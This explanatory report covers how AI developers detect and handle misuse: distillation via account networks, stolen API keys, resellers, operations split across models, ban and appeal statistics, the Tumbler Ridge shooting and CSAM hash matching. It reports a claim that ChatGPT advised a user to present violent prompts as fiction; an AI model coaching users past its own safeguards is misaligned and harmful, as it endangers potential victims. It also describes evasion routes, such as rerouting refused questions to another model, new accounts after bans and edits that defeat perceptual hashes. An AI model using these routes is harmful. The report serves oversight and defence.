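**GTG-50029**, a French-speaking actor working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations in Europe. The actor broke into at least 14 of them, then published a searchable database of people affiliated with a political movement. For the whole month, the actor sent requests to Claude using API keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic does not say how many keys there were, whether any of their owners noticed, or how investigators separated the actor's requests from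 the owners' own.

**The platform for virus researchers.** In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it spread more easily or better evade immunity. Such work can help with vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated because of this mismatch, even though the classifier had blocked the related exchanges.

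The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform routed their traffic through American servers and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform. Investigators may therefore have been able to read the request only because it took another route.

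The classifier worked on the first day, but the bans and takedowns did not keep the operator out. The operator regained access within days of the bans, and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that retain no data. Anthropic does not name the country or institution, give the number of accounts, or say how long the platform had existed. It does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

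### Distillation as a traffic pattern

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. It is a normal technique when the stronger model's developer allows it. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. Each request in illicit distillation may be an ordinary programming or reasoning problem, so the best evidence comes from looking at the traffic as a whole.

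Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign, the largest it has measured, and says Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. Every request included the same added instruction, which told Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Investigators can use a repeated instruction like this to link accounts that otherwise have nothing in common.

The number of requests from one account is a weaker signal. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of less than 860 per account. A business that uses coding agents could plausibly send that many. In another case, Anthropic says, Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, less than many ordinary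 users send.

Anthropic looks for irregular account activity, uses classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities, and tries to trace a whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. When one pool of accounts closed, the activity moved to another, which is a clue that the same customer was behind both. But investigators can't assume that every request in a pool comes from the same customer, because proxy services sell access to several companies at once. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

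Anthropic says it attributes these campaigns to particular companies with high confidence but publishes little of its evidence. Since it also competes with those companies, outside confirmation would be valuable. In the report, Anthropic does not say when Alibaba's campaign began, whether it has ended, or how much of the traffic it blocked before Claude answered.

Google has also reported smaller campaigns against its Gemini models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but names none of them.

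### Stolen keys and unauthorised resellers

Many links between accounts depend on the assumption that each account belongs to the person using it. This assumption fails when someone else obtains the account's API key, a secret code that a program sends with each request so that the developer knows which customer to bill. That person can then send requests as the customer, and the name, payment history and contract on the account are genuine but belong to the victim.

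According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives thieves something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one stolen key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. Another Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor, used them to continue attacking it, and then targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. In each case, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems without breaking into Anthropic's.

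A change in how a stolen key is used may still reveal the theft. If a shop's key is normally used to answer questions about deliveries and is suddenly used to request attack tools, the developer has good reason to contact the shop. The same requests might be normal work for a security company. The developer also has to respond more carefully, because closing the account would punish the victim. Cancelling the key stops the thief, but only until they get another one.

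Stolen keys probably also affect the study of 832 banned accounts. If Anthropic catches an attacker using a stolen key and cancels the key but leaves the customer's account open, the study doesn't include that attacker.

Unauthorised resellers put many people behind one account. In one biology case, a single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A summary that treated the account as one person's would mix that application with the other customers' work. When a reseller keeps switching accounts, each account holds only short fragments of a customer's activity.

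Some people don't know that they are using the model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what they believed was Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic could see what this user wanted, but the request came from an account in a network belonging to Moonshot.

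There are also fake resellers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. These customers' accounts could then be implicated in other people's misuse.

When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they fail. This makes fake accounts more expensive to replace. Verification helps less with a stolen key, because the key's real owner could pass the check without knowing about the theft.

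The market for stolen access appears to be growing. According to SecurityBrief US, Google found that average underground prices for credentials to AI services more than doubled during 2026. Google also described an intruder who entered a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. To the AI provider, this would look like an existing customer trying a new product. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes another attack, in which the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own network addresses.

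### Google's threat reports

Google can sometimes observe both the use of a model and the attack that follows. Besides Gemini, it operates Gmail and owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for clients. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations and on activity in Gemini.

The February edition contains an example of why this helps. A group that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A request for an email address proves very little by itself, but it is strong evidence of misuse when combined with a later attack on that address.

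The match is sometimes looser. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect information on individuals, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see the group attack those people as a direct result, but it later saw the group include similar targets in Pakistan. Anthropic sees less than Google of what happens outside its own services. It says it can no longer see influence operations once they go live, and it relies on public research and data from other companies to learn what happened next.

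Google had not found the propaganda that people made with Gemini anywhere in public, but Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published posts.

The February edition also says more about known groups than Anthropic usually does, naming state-backed hackers from Iran, North Korea and China. They include APT42, UNC2970 and APT31, whose habits security companies have followed for years. Google says their activity triggered Gemini's safety responses, and that it took wider action after the groups made mistakes in hiding themselves. This suggests that investigators relied partly on the groups' carelessness, and more cautious groups might avoid such mistakes.

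Google discloses even less than Anthropic about how each investigation proceeded. For most groups, it says only that it disabled the "assets" involved. It doesn't say how many accounts were involved, when the misuse began or how long it took to respond. Readers therefore can't use the two companies' reports to compare how quickly they find misuse.

Delay matters more as attacks become more automated. In February, Google had not seen government-backed hackers achieve a breakthrough with AI. By May, it had identified its first case of an attacker with a working exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown software flaw, and the attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says its discovery may have prevented this. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly deploying teams of AI agents that work without constant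 direction. SiliconANGLE described one such system that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. An attack that fast would end before a human investigator had finished reading the first day's flags.

### Operations spread over several models

An operator can use a different company's model for each part of the work, so no developer sees all of it. Anthropic describes a China-based studio, GTG-15001, that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users the people on them were real, though about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people.

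Claude wrote the personas' messages. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make the apps convincing, and a third model produced profile pictures. Each of these tasks has innocent uses. Even Anthropic, whose model had the largest role, could not see the deception or the payments from any single exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

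The accounts were more revealing than the conversations. Most of them came from proxy networks in China, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts. It does not say what first exposed this operation or how long the apps had been running. After banning the accounts, Anthropic gave the other AI companies the details that concerned their models. Without those details, the companies might have seen only reply suggestions and portraits.

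Users can also get around a successful block by using several providers. The platform for virus researchers automatically sent questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic could record a refusal while the researcher got an answer elsewhere, and the competitor would receive the question without knowing that Claude's safeguards blocked it. Either company might underestimate the problem unless they shared what they had seen.

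When one of the models in an operation runs on the operator's own machine, the developer has no second company to exchange information with. A China-based researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could investigate only the Claude account.

In another case, a consultant probably based in Bamako used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work on Claude, but the finished platform remained in use because it runs on local models and doesn't need a Claude account.

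## Bans, appeals and referrals to the police

Detection stops misuse only if someone acts on it. After a classifier or an investigator finds a problem, the developer has to choose a response, and a bad choice can lose the advantage of having found the problem early.

### What a developer can do after a flag

| Response | What it does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Withholds one answer | Rephrase the request or ask another model |
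| Warn | Tells the user that they may lose the account | Carry on, perhaps more carefully |
| Restrict | Removes one feature, such as sharing conversations | Use the rest of the service |
| Ban | Closes the account | Open a new one or go to another company |
| Warn other companies | Lets them look for the same user | Continue wherever nobody acts on the warning |
| Tell the police | Involves people who can act outside the service | Continue if the police find no grounds to step in |

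Developers often start with milder responses. In a report on its European services in 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. Users who kept breaking the rules could lose access to one service or their whole account, and those who uploaded CSAM could lose their account immediately.

If a conversation suggests violence, staff make the main decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes these steps:

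1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it.
3. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

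According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI does not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. In rare cases, it may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked.

Companies have to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they have had to decide for themselves when to tell the police about threats of violence, as The Logic noted after a mass shooting in Canada.

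### What ban counts can and cannot measure

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported banning almost eight times as many in the following six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
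| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic does not explain the rise. It could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement. The count has also fallen before, from the 1.1 million bans that Anthropic (2025) reported for the second half of 2024 to the 690,000 that the company reported for the first half of 2025. That drop of more than a third does not show that misuse fell by the same proportion.

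A ban count is a poor measure of misuse partly because it counts accounts, not people or harm. Moonshot's network used thousands of accounts, while the consultant working for Mali's intelligence service used one. Anthropic also bans people for creating an account from an unsupported location, so a student there who wants homework help adds as much to the total as a criminal writing ransomware.

The appeal figures are a poor measure of accuracy. They exclude misuse that went undetected, and many people whom Anthropic wrongly bans probably never appeal. If one in ten of them appealed and all of those appeals succeeded, the 42,000 reversals in early 2026 would imply 420,000 mistaken bans, or 3.7% of the total. Some reversals may also follow a correct detection, for example if a thief misused a customer's account and the customer then asked for it back.

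The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is more worrying, because it could mean a larger share of bans were mistakes. But Anthropic may have reviewed appeals more generously, or different kinds of users may have appealed.

OpenAI publishes no equivalent worldwide figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of child safety reports and government requests for data, but not the number of bans, appeals or referrals to the police. In October 2025, the company said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. That figure doesn't show how many accounts were involved, because a network can have a handful of accounts or thousands.

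OpenAI publishes enforcement data for the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that the "suspension" category includes warnings. Counting every recorded suspension as a user who lost access would therefore give too high a number.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests from law enforcement and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. These figures count only requests made to OpenAI, so they do not show how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

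### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at a local secondary school before killing herself, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

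The letter does not describe the conversations, but The Wall Street Journal reported that they included scenarios involving gun violence. Seek Your Sounds quoted the threshold at the time as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Violent scenarios with no date or named victim could seriously worry a reviewer without meeting that threshold.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about what happened inside the company. OpenAI confirmed that staff considered a referral to the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to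 the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

Mark Stacey's wife worked at the school and died in the attack. In a separate complaint, he alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice and that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. The court has not ruled on these claims.

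Van Rootselaar got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account. Although OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, the company found the account only after the authorities had published her name. This is a serious weakness of a ban without a referral. OpenAI's 2024 system tracked violations account by account, so unless the company links a new account to the old one, the user starts again with a clean record. OpenAI had not told anyone outside the company about the earlier warning either.

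OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The provincial government says it had a previously arranged meeting with OpenAI the day after the attack, and that the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter there. The province says OpenAI asked for the RCMP's contact details the day after that meeting.

### What OpenAI, Canada and the courts have done since

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February and threatened to change the law if the company did not act quickly, according to Carrier Management (2026). In the letter two days later, O'Leary said OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria in the previous months. Reviewers no longer need a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before referring an account, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI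 would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

O’Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds that trigger automated flags. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP. Publishing the results would show how many more people the looser criteria affect, which is hard to judge from a single case chosen because it ended in a massacre.

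Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Digital Safety Act, in June 2026. The bill would make chatbot companies report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police about dangerous users, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). It would also introduce crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

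By September, survivors and families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman in California, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit that month. OpenAI first argued that Canadian courts should hear the cases because the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. Sharma replied that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States.

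OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations quoted in the lawsuits secret. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, allowing only narrow redactions for weapons guidance and references to third parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The parties still have to settle how much of the complete logs to publish.

In a motion that became public days later, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It rejected a comparison with psychotherapists, who can have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It said more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction, and that it sent its last message, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing", on the day of the attack.

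OpenAI says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers support its claim that the model often behaved as intended, but so many refusals to one person are also a strong warning about that person, even if each refusal worked. The court has scheduled a hearing on the motion for 11 February 2027.

OpenAI has also denied that it had a duty to warn in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account and considered calling the police.

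### Whether companies should have a duty to report

The case for a duty to report is that a company may be the only one to see a warning, and it has commercial reasons to stay quiet. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Nobody can know whether it would have, since that depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have let them do, but without a call they had no chance to act on the warning. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want a regulator to oversee decisions about when to report, instead of leaving them to each company.

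Users who write violent fiction, describe frightening thoughts or vent about people they hate may be referred to the police even though they would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because a visit from the police can be distressing. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some of those who most need help may stop talking about what is wrong.

Suppose a company's reviewers see 10,000 users a year who discuss violence in a worrying way, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 40 users to the police, including three of the ten. Under a looser rule, it reports 2,000, including eight. With the looser rule, the company reports five more attackers, but it also sends the police the private conversations of 1,955 more harmless people. These numbers are invented, but any company that loosens its criteria faces a similar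 trade-off.

Penalties could push companies towards the looser rule. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of global revenue, would encourage companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. The worry is reasonable if a regulator punishes missed threats but not needless reports. Requiring companies to publish their criteria puts less pressure on them than requiring them to report every threat, and it would let outsiders see when each company refers a chat to the police.

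Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, favours a narrow duty to report that protects users' privacy. She told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal minimum would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If so, a law might not have changed the outcome, since OpenAI said it made no report because the case did not meet that policy. The main disagreement is therefore over how imminent a threat must be before a company has to report it. To cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, a law would have to require reports about people who raise serious concern but have named no target or date, and most mistaken reports would also come from such cases.

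A company could also reduce the harm of a mistaken report by sending the police only what they need to assess the threat, instead of a user's whole history. The company would still have to read private conversations to find the threat, so this would not satisfy people who object to the monitoring itself.

### When there is no account to ban

The developer of a downloaded model has no account to ban and no conversation to give to the police. An inference host, which rents out access to someone else's model, has both, but it needs its own reviewers and its own threshold for referring users to the police. OpenAI's promises to Canada do not bind these hosts.

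Users who dislike one company's safeguards can also leave. According to OpenAI, after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer ChatGPT and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If such a user moves to another online service, the company that runs it could notice the same warning signs, but if they run a model on their own computer, the police may find the conversations only when they seize the computer.

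## Hash matching against lists of known abuse images

A developer has to work out the writer's intent to judge a suspicious message, but some abuse images are much easier to recognise because the same files circulate for years. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American organisation that collects companies' reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one child's abuse have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material it has received over 20 years. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent it in 2025 were unique.

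Once someone has identified an image as abuse, a service can search for copies automatically by comparing short fingerprints called hashes.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A program computes an exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, from every bit of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Exact hashes are quick to look up and very unlikely to match the wrong file by accident, but they miss copies that differ even slightly. Saving a JPEG as a PNG changes the file even though the picture looks the same, and many apps also change the file by recompressing pictures when people send them.

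A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) calls Microsoft's PhotoDNA the most widespread perceptual method for finding CSAM. Microsoft has not fully disclosed how it works, so PDQ, which Facebook released as open source in 2019, makes a better example. In outline, PDQ does the following:

1. It shrinks the picture, converts it to greyscale and smooths it into a grid of 64 by 64 points.
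2. It turns the grid into 256 numbers that describe the picture's broad patterns of light and dark.
3. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit hash, short enough to store as a line of text. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), hashes can show whether two files are the same or similar without the original image. An organisation can therefore give companies a list of hashes without sending them illegal pictures. For videos, PhotoDNA applies a similar method to selected frames.

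### One match, worked through

To compare two PDQ hashes, a program counts the bits that differ. If the pictures are unrelated, each bit has roughly an even chance of differing, so about 128 of the 256 should differ. McKeown and Buchanan checked this in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (2023), using about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photos. The pairs differed by an average of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8.

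Copies of the same picture have hashes that are much closer together. Meta recommends declaring a match when two hashes differ by 31 bits or fewer. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), a version of PDQ for the Go programming language, uses the same threshold by default. Some descriptions give 30 instead, which makes almost no difference because a normal PDQ hash has as many 1s as 0s, so two such hashes always differ by an even number of bits.

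Suppose a user uploads a copy of a listed image in a new file format, and its hash differs from the listed one in 2 bits. The service declares a match because 2 is below the threshold of 31. It does not flag a holiday photo whose hash differs in 126 bits. It might also miss a heavily edited copy of the listed image whose hash differs in 46 bits, although any person would see that it was the same picture.

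Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from Australian police investigations. At a threshold of 30, it matched 99.96% of copies converted to a new file format but missed just over half of those altered by a more intrusive kind of edit. They concluded that PDQ is reliable when nobody is trying to defeat it.

A looser threshold would catch more edited copies, but it would also begin to match harmless pictures. The table estimates how many of a million harmless uploads would match a list of 10 million hashes by chance. It assumes that differences between unrelated pictures follow a bell curve with the average and spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured.

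| Largest difference that counts as a match | Harmless uploads that match by chance, per million |
|---|---|
| 31 bits | Effectively none |
| 60 bits | Effectively none |
| 70 bits | About 8 |
| 83 bits | Nearly 200,000 |

As the matching threshold is loosened, chance matches stay negligible over a wide range and then rise extremely fast. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a loose PDQ threshold of 32.5% of the bits, or about 83, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images. The rate in any such test rises with the length of the list, because each extra hash gives a harmless image another chance to match.

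The bell curve also doesn't account for pictures that look alike. The closest of McKeown and Buchanan's random pairs differed in only 10 bits. That would almost never happen by chance, so the two photos were probably nearly identical. A threshold of 60 may therefore produce more false matches than the table suggests. Dalins and colleagues would have needed a threshold near 60 to catch the most heavily altered copies, and they warned that it would increase false matches.

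PhotoDNA has the same trade-off, but its thresholds are on a different scale because its hash is 144 numbers instead of 256 bits. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, tested it on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, which should be a hard case. No two photos matched at a threshold of 200, but 0.3% had a false match at 225, 3.3% at 400 and 19% at 500. In a larger and more varied collection, one of the closest pairs was two photos apparently taken moments apart.

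Steinebach thinks NCMEC's claim that PhotoDNA wrongly matches fewer than one image in a trillion may be unrealistic. His own tests suggest a threshold between 150 and 175, or lower for services that check billions of images against a long list.

### Who keeps the lists

NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had chosen to use this list, which contained more than 12.1 million hashes.

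The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material and has it removed, keeps its own lists. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, British law treats a generated image as a photograph if nobody could distinguish it from one. IWF puts such images on its main hash list and illegal cartoons and other non-photographic images on a separate list.

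For other lists, the people pictured submit the hashes. StopNCII lets adults do this for intimate images that someone has shared or threatens to share without their consent, and NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for images taken before a person turned 18.

A new abuse image usually reaches NCMEC's list after someone, such as a moderator at a social network, notices and reports it. NCMEC's analysts then label and review the image and add its hash to the list. Any participating company that checks the updated list can then find copies of the image. If the company rescans its older files, it can also find copies that users uploaded before anyone knew about the image.

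### What companies have to report

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it on their services. The law does not require them to search for CSAM, and using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. A company that scans every upload may therefore report far more than a competitor that scans less but has the same amount of CSAM on its service.

Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total. NCMEC makes the reports available to the police, but a report is useful only if it helps them find someone. More than 10% of the industry's reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place.

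This was true of more than half the reports from each of 12 companies that NCMEC named. They included Amazon AI Services, Elon Musk's X.AI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon AI Services and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

### Training data, uploads and outputs

A developer can run hash matching at three points. The first is before training, when it can scan the training data so that the model does not learn from abuse images. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot detect misuse of the model, because the model does not exist yet.

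Scanning uploads is much more useful for detecting misuse. Someone might upload an abuse image and ask a model to alter or describe it. A match links a known illegal image to a particular account, and the developer may also have the accompanying prompt. The developer can then block the request, report the user and check what else the account has done.

The developer can also hash each picture the model generates, but few will match, because an output has to look almost exactly like a listed image. That could happen if the model reproduced a training image or barely changed an uploaded one.

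### New images, and classifiers that look for them

The hash of a newly generated picture usually differs from every listed hash about as much as a holiday photo's hash does. This is true even if the picture depicts a child whose real abuse images are on the list, because a hash records patterns of light and dark, not who is in the picture. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its experts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened, which hash matching cannot do.

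Adding a generated image's hash to a list stops further copies of the image on services that use the list. But the person who made it can produce another in seconds, and analysts would have to find and review that one separately. Hash matching worked well against CSAM because offenders kept sharing the same files, which they have less need to do when they can generate new images.

Steinebach argues that detecting new material requires AI classifiers. These classifiers estimate from the image itself whether it shows sexual abuse and whether the person in it is a child, so they can flag images that nobody has reported. A developer can run one on uploads and on each output before the user sees it.

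A classifier's result is less certain than a hash match. A match at a strict threshold means the picture is almost certainly one that trained analysts have already judged to be abuse. A classifier estimates whether a picture shows abuse, and it may mistake a young-looking adult for a child or an innocent family photo for abuse. Steinebach notes that slight changes to an image can also make a classifier miss nudity or get someone's age wrong. Because abuse images are a tiny share of ordinary uploads, even a classifier that is rarely wrong could produce mostly false alarms, as with the text classifiers described earlier.

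The consequences of an error depend on where the classifier runs. If it wrongly blocks a generated picture, the user can ask for another, but an error that leads the company to report a parent to the police does much more harm. A developer could reasonably block outputs on fairly weak suspicion and still have a person look at the picture before reporting anyone.

These classifiers are hard to build because most companies cannot legally collect the images needed to train and test them. IWF can legally view and keep such images, and says it has helped technology companies develop and train safety tools for many years.

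### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". Amazon had submitted 380,000 of the reports, and OpenAI had submitted the second most, 75,000.

Six months later, Bloomberg discovered that Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it planned to use for training AI models, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon had reported every match with a list of known CSAM. It said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year therefore did not involve anyone generating an abuse image.

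Many of the matches may not have been CSAM. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which "yields a high percentage of false positives". Amazon gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how many of the reports were mistakes.

NCMEC could not check either, because Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their hashes and did not explain where Amazon had found the images. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable" and said other companies' AI-related reports had included information she could pass to the police. By the end of 2025, Amazon AI Services had submitted more than 1.1 million of the about 1.5 million AI-related reports from all sources.

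Amazon says that when it set up a separate reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would not contain enough information to act on, because the data came from third parties. The channel was supposed to keep these reports from diluting Amazon's more useful ones. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Both accounts could be true, since the warning Amazon describes was about missing information and did not mention false positives.

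A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data. If Amazon deletes a harmless picture from a collection of millions, it loses almost nothing, whereas keeping an abuse image could harm the model and the victim. But each report takes time at an organisation trying to find children in danger. Amazon could have deleted everything above the loose threshold and had staff review the weaker matches before reporting them, although viewing so many possible abuse images would have been expensive and distressing.

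### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Pfefferkorn also blames NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical instructions, the checkbox was for files believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also ticked it for real abuse images in training data, uploads of known CSAM and text prompts that asked for CSAM. These reports looked alike unless the company added an explanation.

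She and her colleagues had interviewed NCMEC about this in February 2025, months before the misleading figures appeared. She thought NCMEC needed more specific options and should have corrected the public misunderstanding sooner. Politicians had cited the figures in support of a Senate bill, and people could have wrongly concluded that Amazon's models were unusually prone to producing CSAM.

NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year effort to modernise its systems, partly to allow clearer reports. But it said that companies have almost complete control over what they include, and that improving the form would not help if they withhold information. It wrote of Amazon that "they choose not to give detail."

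Both criticisms seem fair. A checkbox for "known CSAM found in training data" would have prevented most of the confusion with very little effort from Amazon. But NCMEC still wouldn't have known which matches were false, and the police still would have had no one to look for.

### What the other reports contained

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports. The figures below come from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, and most are rounded down.

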